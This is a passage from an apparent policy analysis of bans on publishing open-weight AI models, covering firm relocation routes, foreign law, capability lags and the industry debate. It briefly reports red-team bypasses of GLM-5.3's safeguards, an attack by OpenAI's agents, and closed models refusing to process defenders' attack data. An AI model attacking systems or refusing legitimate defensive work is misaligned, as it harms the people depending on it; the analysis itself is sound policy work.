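A firm that moves abroad may also lose its best defence, the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when closely affiliated with American ones. A London subsidiary that published the weights could not argue that the ban violated its own freedom of speech.

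### Firm A's three routes

The cheapest route is for Firm A's London subsidiary to publish the current model, but it is also the easiest to stop. If executives in California order the upload, part of the conduct takes place in the United States, so the US government could prosecute them and fine the parent company without Britain's help. The route would work better if the London staff really made the decision themselves, but the parent would then have to explain why it had given them a file it could not lawfully publish.

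Moving before the next training run gives the firm a much better legal position, because the new weights never exist in the United States. The next model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 50,000 of them would take:

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months

At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $280 million. Firm A could rent that much capacity in several countries, but the cloud company would probably be American or depend on Nvidia for future chips. The Commerce Department could also put the relocated firm on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American items to listed companies.

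Staff matter more than chips when a firm relocates. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that foreign-born employees make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading US laboratories. Some of them have become citizens, and permanent residents count as US persons. But a researcher on a temporary visa who moves to Paris is no longer a US person, so a ban that applied to US persons abroad would not cover that researcher. Firm A could have its foreign staff run the release and keep its American staff out of it. Rebuilding the team would still take perhaps a year, and Firm A leads rival open models by only six months.

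The third route is to let some staff leave and start a company abroad. For example, ten researchers could resign, move to Singapore and train a model from scratch with money from new investors. California does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join or start a competitor, and Americans have a constitutional right to travel, though the government can revoke a passport on national security grounds. Taking Firm A's files would be theft, but the researchers would be free to use their general skills. If Firm A gave them its training methods, that would not be theft, and today it could send most such technology to Singapore without a licence.

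A prosecutor would therefore look for evidence that the departure was a sham. If Firm A had promised the founders money in return for an open release, that agreement could be a conspiracy. If the firm had simply failed to keep them, the government could act only against US citizens in the group, under a statute that covered them abroad. The government could also discourage investors, but existing limits on American investment in foreign AI companies concern China, so a US venture fund could lawfully back the Singapore company unless Congress changed the rules.

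An ordinary ban would stop the subsidiary but would be hard to enforce against the new company. However, starting a new company is the slowest of the three routes, and the founders have to give up the model Firm A has already trained.

### The European Union

A developer in the EU does not need permission to publish weights, but it has duties under the AI Act. For ordinary general-purpose models, it must prepare technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. ComplexDiscovery explains that developers who release weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. Firm A would not be exempt, because the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk and the firm's current model is above the compute threshold for that category.

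The firm would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. It could argue that its model is not dangerous despite the amount of compute used to train it. Protecting the weights against theft would make sense only until the firm published them.

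Moving to Paris would change little, since the EU AI Act already covers a Californian company that offers its model in the EU. A developer can try to avoid this by excluding Europeans in its licence, as Meta did for the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text. But a licence term does not keep a downloadable file out of Europe. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases publicly.

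The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Firm A would still profit from the release after a 3% fine. A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is also reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

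The Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. After the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman publicly mentioned using this power in "extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes that public mention as a new step. A recall cannot retrieve published weights, so the Commission would have to restrict the release before the upload. The Act has no general waiting period that would give it time to do so.

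The EU's AI Office also has limited capacity. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

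France would probably welcome Firm A. Mistral, the leading French developer, is strongly committed to open weights, which Özcan and colleagues connect to the French government's aim of sovereignty in AI. When they wrote in 2025, Mistral had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs, but a French company has the same duties under the Act as any other. Moving to France would therefore not help a firm avoid safety testing, though it might suit one that had tested its model and objected only to an American ban.

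### Britain

Britain has no AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot forbid a release, so Firm A could publish its weights from London without seeking permission.

British ministers can restrict electronic transfers of technology under the Export Control Act 2002, and these could include an upload. But section 8 of the Act protects communication in the ordinary course of scientific research and making information generally available to the public, which ministers may restrict only as far as necessary. The government could reasonably argue that stopping Firm A from releasing a very dangerous model met this test, though it would first have to write an order that covered the model.

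An older criminal law might already apply to a model that is good at hacking. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an "article", including a program or data, "believing that it is likely to be used" in a hacking crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Prosecutors would have to consider the model's many lawful uses, and Parliament did not write the section with AI models in mind. But if Firm A's chief executive had read a report predicting that criminals would use the weights to attack hospitals, this belief would not be hard to prove.

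This makes Britain less safe than it looks for someone trying to escape an American indictment. The extradition treaty between the two countries covers conduct that both make punishable by a year or more in prison. Britain has no crime that matches a bare ban on publication, but a British judge who thought the release could be a section 3A offence might find that it met the treaty's requirement.

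### China

The Chinese government encourages open models but is preparing powers to restrict them. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, including through open-source releases.

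The Chinese proposal is clearer than US export rules about the first upload. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman said that developers who open-source controlled AI technology would automatically get a licence, in most cases as soon as they reported the release. Publishing a controlled model would therefore count as an export, but one that officials would normally allow. Installing the model on servers abroad would also count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or app would not.

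The automatic licence would presumably not help with technology on the prohibited list. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Nearly every frontier model can do both to some degree. For Chinese developers, the most important open question is probably whether officials would treat a general-purpose model's weights as technology for generating malicious code.

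Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release. In July, Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about going further by restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

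Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds both aims in a speech that month in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. The October proposal fits that reading, since it would let releases continue but give officials a procedure for stopping them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece in Singapore's Straits Times, interprets the proposal in much the same way.

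China is therefore a poor place for Firm A to relocate, even apart from the American restrictions on dealing with Chinese AI companies. The firm would be leaving a government that might refuse permission for one that could grant it and later withdraw it, with far less interference from the courts.

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both try to attract AI companies, and neither has a law that specifically requires permission to publish weights. Both also build on open models. Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think use Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. An Emirati research institute has published the weights of its own Falcon models since 2023.

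Singapore offers firms a stable base for raising capital and operating worldwide, but it does not promise to protect them from their home countries. In July 2026 its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, told a forum that the home country's government decides whether a technology company may leave for Singapore, as China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports.

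The Emirates have no extradition treaty with the United States, which might attract an executive who fears prosecution. But their data centres depend on advanced American chips that need US export licences. If Washington made the next shipment conditional on stopping Firm A's release, the Emirati government would have a strong reason to agree. It could also hand over the firm's chief executive, because it can do so without a treaty.

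### Encryption, RISC-V and Manus

American encryption companies faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when they could not freely export strong products. In 1998 Network Associates arranged for its Dutch subsidiary to sell an international version of the encryption program PGP, which a Swiss company had built from source code that PGP's developers had lawfully exported in printed books. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary with Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a popular encryption library outside the United States. The export rules also restricted Americans from giving technical help to foreign encryption developers, so RSA had to keep its American engineers out of the work.

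Both companies sold strong encryption abroad, and in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules, which removed most of the reason to develop it elsewhere. The precedent supports the warning that controls can push work overseas. But developing a frontier model abroad would be much more expensive than developing encryption there was. Two skilled programmers could write an encryption library on ordinary computers, while Firm A would need 50,000 specialised chips and a large part of its staff.

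RISC-V is a free standard for the basic instructions that computer chips follow. The foundation that maintains it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried that US trade policy might disrupt their work. The standard was already public, so US export law did not restrict it even before the move. The move reassured foreign members, but American companies and engineers who contribute to RISC-V remained under US law, including any rule that Congress or the Commerce Department might adopt later. In 2023, several members of Congress asked the department to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V.

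Manus is the closest case to a frontier AI firm leaving its home country, although it makes AI agents and was not trying to publish weights. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until summer 2025, when it laid off staff in China and presented Manus as a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The move followed a $75 million funding round led by the American fund Benchmark. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that incorporating in Singapore let the firm avoid US limits on investing in Chinese AI companies. Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025.

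Four months later, on 27 April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the sale. It was the first foreign takeover in AI that China had publicly blocked under its 2021 investment-review rules. *Manus 16个月* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes the decision more to where Manus had done its core research than to where it was registered, and adds that the technology and training data raised separate export questions. Singapore's government did not object.

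Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. By September, Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Huxiu points out that Meta kept what it had learned from running the product on its own platforms, because no order could remove that knowledge.

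Beijing then made such moves harder. New rules on investing abroad took effect on 1 July, and *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) describes their effect on companies that use Singapore as a gateway. Since 15 September, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country in cases involving risks to industrial and technological security, according to IANS's *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). The October export proposal would also require a company to register if control of listed Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner.

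The United States could copy some of this by reviewing sales of companies that had recently left and requiring a licence before a firm transferred its training methods abroad. Courts would almost certainly not let it keep researchers and their families in the country just because of what the researchers know, so Americans could still leave to found a new company abroad, which Chinese engineers can no longer reliably do.

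Regulators also had more time in the Manus case than they would have with Firm A. They could reverse the sale four months after Meta completed it because Manus still existed as a separate business that Meta could give up. If a relocated company had published a model's weights in December, an order in April would not have recovered them.

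## Whether a domestic ban reduces what is available

Even if Firm A stays in the United States and obeys the ban, a foreign developer may soon publish a model that is just as good. In that case the ban delays dangerous capabilities but does not prevent them. The effect of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do with the time.

### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, which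 put it almost three months behind Kimi.

These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

Other methods mostly give longer lags. For each day from January to late May 2026, the research group Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last time the leading closed model was not clearly better. That was four months earlier on average, or six if the open model had to have the higher score. In May, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind leading American models on nine tests.

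The choice of tests explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models on 17 tests. The lag was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. Developers of open models may be training towards the public tests. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host would make the lag look longer than it is.

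For a publication ban, hacking ability matters more than the overall score. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. The best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index and found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

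These figures show how old the closed models are that open models match today, but the effect of a ban depends on how long open models will take to match *today's* closed ones. Nobody can measure that yet, and the wait could be longer or shorter than past lags. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That should help American developers stay ahead. But Chinese developers can catch up faster by distilling American models. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot had already denied such accusations, and several researchers doubted that it would have had enough time (ComplexDiscovery).

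### Chinese weights in American companies

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China investigated for seven months why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their joint report of 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems, and that no American open-weight model competed with them on both price and performance.

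Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, and estimates that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

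The chairmen's first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative to the Chinese models. Their report found that none existed, but Amazon published Ergo 11 days later, which may already have weakened that finding. A broad publication ban would work against these recommendations, since it would stop American developers from offering a downloadable substitute while the Chinese models stayed online.

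### What a delay is worth

If a foreign model of equal ability appears *m* months after Firm A would have published, the ban buys *m* months. Take a model that is good at hacking, and keep the earlier estimate that publishing it would cause $400 million of expected damage. Suppose that:

- defenders need 12 months to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, and the damage would be spread evenly over that time, at about $33 million a month;
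- defenders get hosted access during the ban, so they can start fixing before attackers have any weights;
- the ban costs Firm A the $150 million it expected to gain;
- people who need the weights themselves lose $10 million a month until the foreign model arrives.

| | Foreign model after 3 months | Foreign model after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided | $100 million | $400 million |
| Firm A's loss | $150 million | $150 million |
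| Users' loss | $30 million | $180 million |
| Net result of the ban | A loss of $80 million | A gain of $70 million |

In 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that the American lead in AI was probably closer to three months than to the often-cited 18 months (HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*).

Each month of delay is worth about $23 million on these assumptions, so the ban breaks even when:

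*m* = 150 ÷ 23.3 ≈ 6.4 months

Firm A's six-month lead over its open rivals is just short of that threshold. Measured lags in hacking ability range from four to seven months, so some are shorter than the threshold and some are longer. After month 12, a longer delay has only drawbacks, because defenders have finished their work.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the expected damage were twice as high, the benefits of even a three-month delay would exceed its costs by $20 million. If the danger were a biological weapon with no available defence, the risk would not fade after a year, and an 18-month delay would avoid $600 million of damage instead of $400 million. But if defenders did not use the delay to prepare, the dangerous year would begin later and the ban would achieve almost nothing. The government could reduce the ban's cost by letting Firm A publish as soon as an equivalent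 foreign model was available.

The example assumes that Firm A is ahead of every foreign open model. If one is already as good, *m* is zero and the ban has only drawbacks. Amazon's Ergo appears to be such a case, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher and had been public for almost four weeks when Ergo was released. Banning Ergo would have delayed very little, unless it is better than Kimi at something dangerous that the overall score doesn't reflect.

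A ban would delay access the most if it stopped a release by one of the leading closed developers, but they don't publish the weights of their best models. For now, a ban would mainly guard against one of them deciding to publish them, or against another American developer publishing a model better than the Chinese open ones.

### The case for penalties

Supporters of penalties think a delay of a few months can be enough to prevent serious harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated hacking tools by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can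 download, had similarly strong abilities. No law required Anthropic to withhold the weights, but if the company had wanted to publish them, a ban would have given defenders the same five months.

Defenders who use a delay to find vulnerabilities and write fixes also have to deliver those fixes to users before attackers get an equally good model. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

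Supporters also point out that a law would need to bind only a handful of companies. In the 1 September ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four most capable models were closed and the next four were open. A ban with a high threshold could therefore cover the most dangerous releases without affecting thousands of smaller models. This is a good argument for a narrow ban, but a domestic ban would not stop the foreign developers behind some of those four open models.

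Their diplomatic argument about those developers is that the United States can hardly ask China to keep its most dangerous weights private while letting American companies publish theirs. Chinese limits are plausible. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and first gave access to selected security partners (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect Chinese officials to let developers release basic models freely, review frontier ones for security and keep the most sensitive inside the country.

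If both governments held back such models, the delay could grow from three months to 18, which would turn the ban in the example from a loss into a gain. But China might restrict its best models for its own reasons, or it might welcome an American ban and keep publishing. A ban that Congress could relax if China did not reciprocate would reduce the risk from China continuing to publish.

### The case against

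Opponents of a ban first cite competition and price. On hacking tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI's testers found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In July nearly 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association asked the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese open models, arguing that small companies would pay more and depend on a few large American suppliers. A ban on American releases would let these start-ups keep using Chinese models but would remove the domestic competition.

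A ban would also hurt researchers, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires the weights themselves. An exemption for private sharing would protect established laboratories, but an independent researcher whom no developer knows or trusts would probably still lose access.

The loss of influence abroad may be larger. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the largest family of models on Hugging Face, and that other people had built more than 100,000 versions from it. The House chairmen believe China's government wants this adoption to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. If American developers could not publish competitive models, programmers in other countries would have more reason to build on Qwen or Kimi. Some American developers might also move abroad, whereas the Manhattan Institute's antitrust safe harbour is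 meant to encourage the opposite.

A ban would also concentrate power. A company that rents a hosted model depends on its supplier and on whoever can give the supplier orders. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic cut off every customer of two models, but it would not have affected anyone running downloaded weights on their own machines. Supporters of a ban worry about this same independence, because no government can cut off an attacker who has the weights either.

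A ban could push people towards models that no American regulator supervises. Anthropic's researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. A business that wants to run its own model and can't get a well-tested American one may choose something like GLM-5.3. This matters much more for ordinary users, who rarely remove safeguards on purpose, than for serious attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an American open model too.

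### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Many of these arguments appear in the open letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on 24 July 2026. It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google soon joined, and the later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 names. That list includes Amazon, which was absent in July, and DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, but not Anthropic.

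The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". In their view, defenders need models as good as the attackers', outside researchers find flaws that a closed developer misses, and relying on a few closed suppliers would create single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

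Many of them have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Meta publishes weights. Anthropic has the opposite interest. The letter is also less specific than the headlines suggested, because it does not explain what should happen when a model fails a safety test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they help competition and give customers control, but he rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

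The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a developer should have to prove before releasing a very capable model.

### MacCarthy's middle position

MacCarthy would outlaw only models that fail a risk review, whether open or closed. Users can strip out an open model's safeguards, but he responds that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. That comparison is not very convincing, because the developer of a closed model can detect the attempt and block the customer.

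MacCarthy is more persuasive on enforcement. Tony Peng objected that bad actors abroad would just download a banned model. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, so running the model well requires expensive hardware that few people own. A ban would probably stop ordinary businesses from using such models and make them inconvenient for amateurs. A foreign intelligence agency or a well-funded gang could use servers elsewhere, and MacCarthy accepts that this part of the problem needs international cooperation.

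His proposal would also cover foreign models, unlike a penalty on American publishers alone. Developers would have to pass the American review before selling or distributing a model in the United States, which would give China a commercial reason to cooperate. That seems fairer to Firm A, but DoorDash and Airbnb might have to replace models they rely on. A Chinese developer that earns nothing from their use of its model would also have little reason to pay for a review, so the committees or the companies using the model might have to arrange the testing instead.

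### Which disagreements data could settle

Much of the argument is about facts that researchers could measure.

| Question | Evidence so far | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will foreign open models match an American model's dangerous skills? | Lags of roughly four to seven months in hacking | The same private tests on every leading model, including tests of biological skills |
| Do defenders use the delay? | More than 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview | The share that users had fixed before GLM-5.3 came out |
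| Do open weights help attackers more than defenders? | Individual incidents on both sides | Incident reports that name the models each side used |
| What do users choose if they can't get American weights? | Heavy use of Qwen and other Chinese models | How many companies switch to Ergo, and what they used before |
| Would China restrict its own releases? | Proposed controls and one short voluntary delay | Whether officials actually stop a major release |

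The evidence on attackers and defenders is especially thin. Public reports cited by the House chairmen said that the attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models, but not whether a closed model would have refused to help. Open models have also been used for defense. Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents after leading American closed models refused to process the attack data.

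The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the risk-research group SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different targets. A large technology company may well gain more from an open model than its attackers do, while a hospital with two IT staff probably gains less than its attackers.

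Better data would not settle the whole dispute. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time a published model has caused such harm, nobody can withdraw it. Two people could agree that a ban delays availability by exactly five months and still disagree about whether a small reduction in the chance of mass deaths justifies giving a few companies and officials more control over AI.
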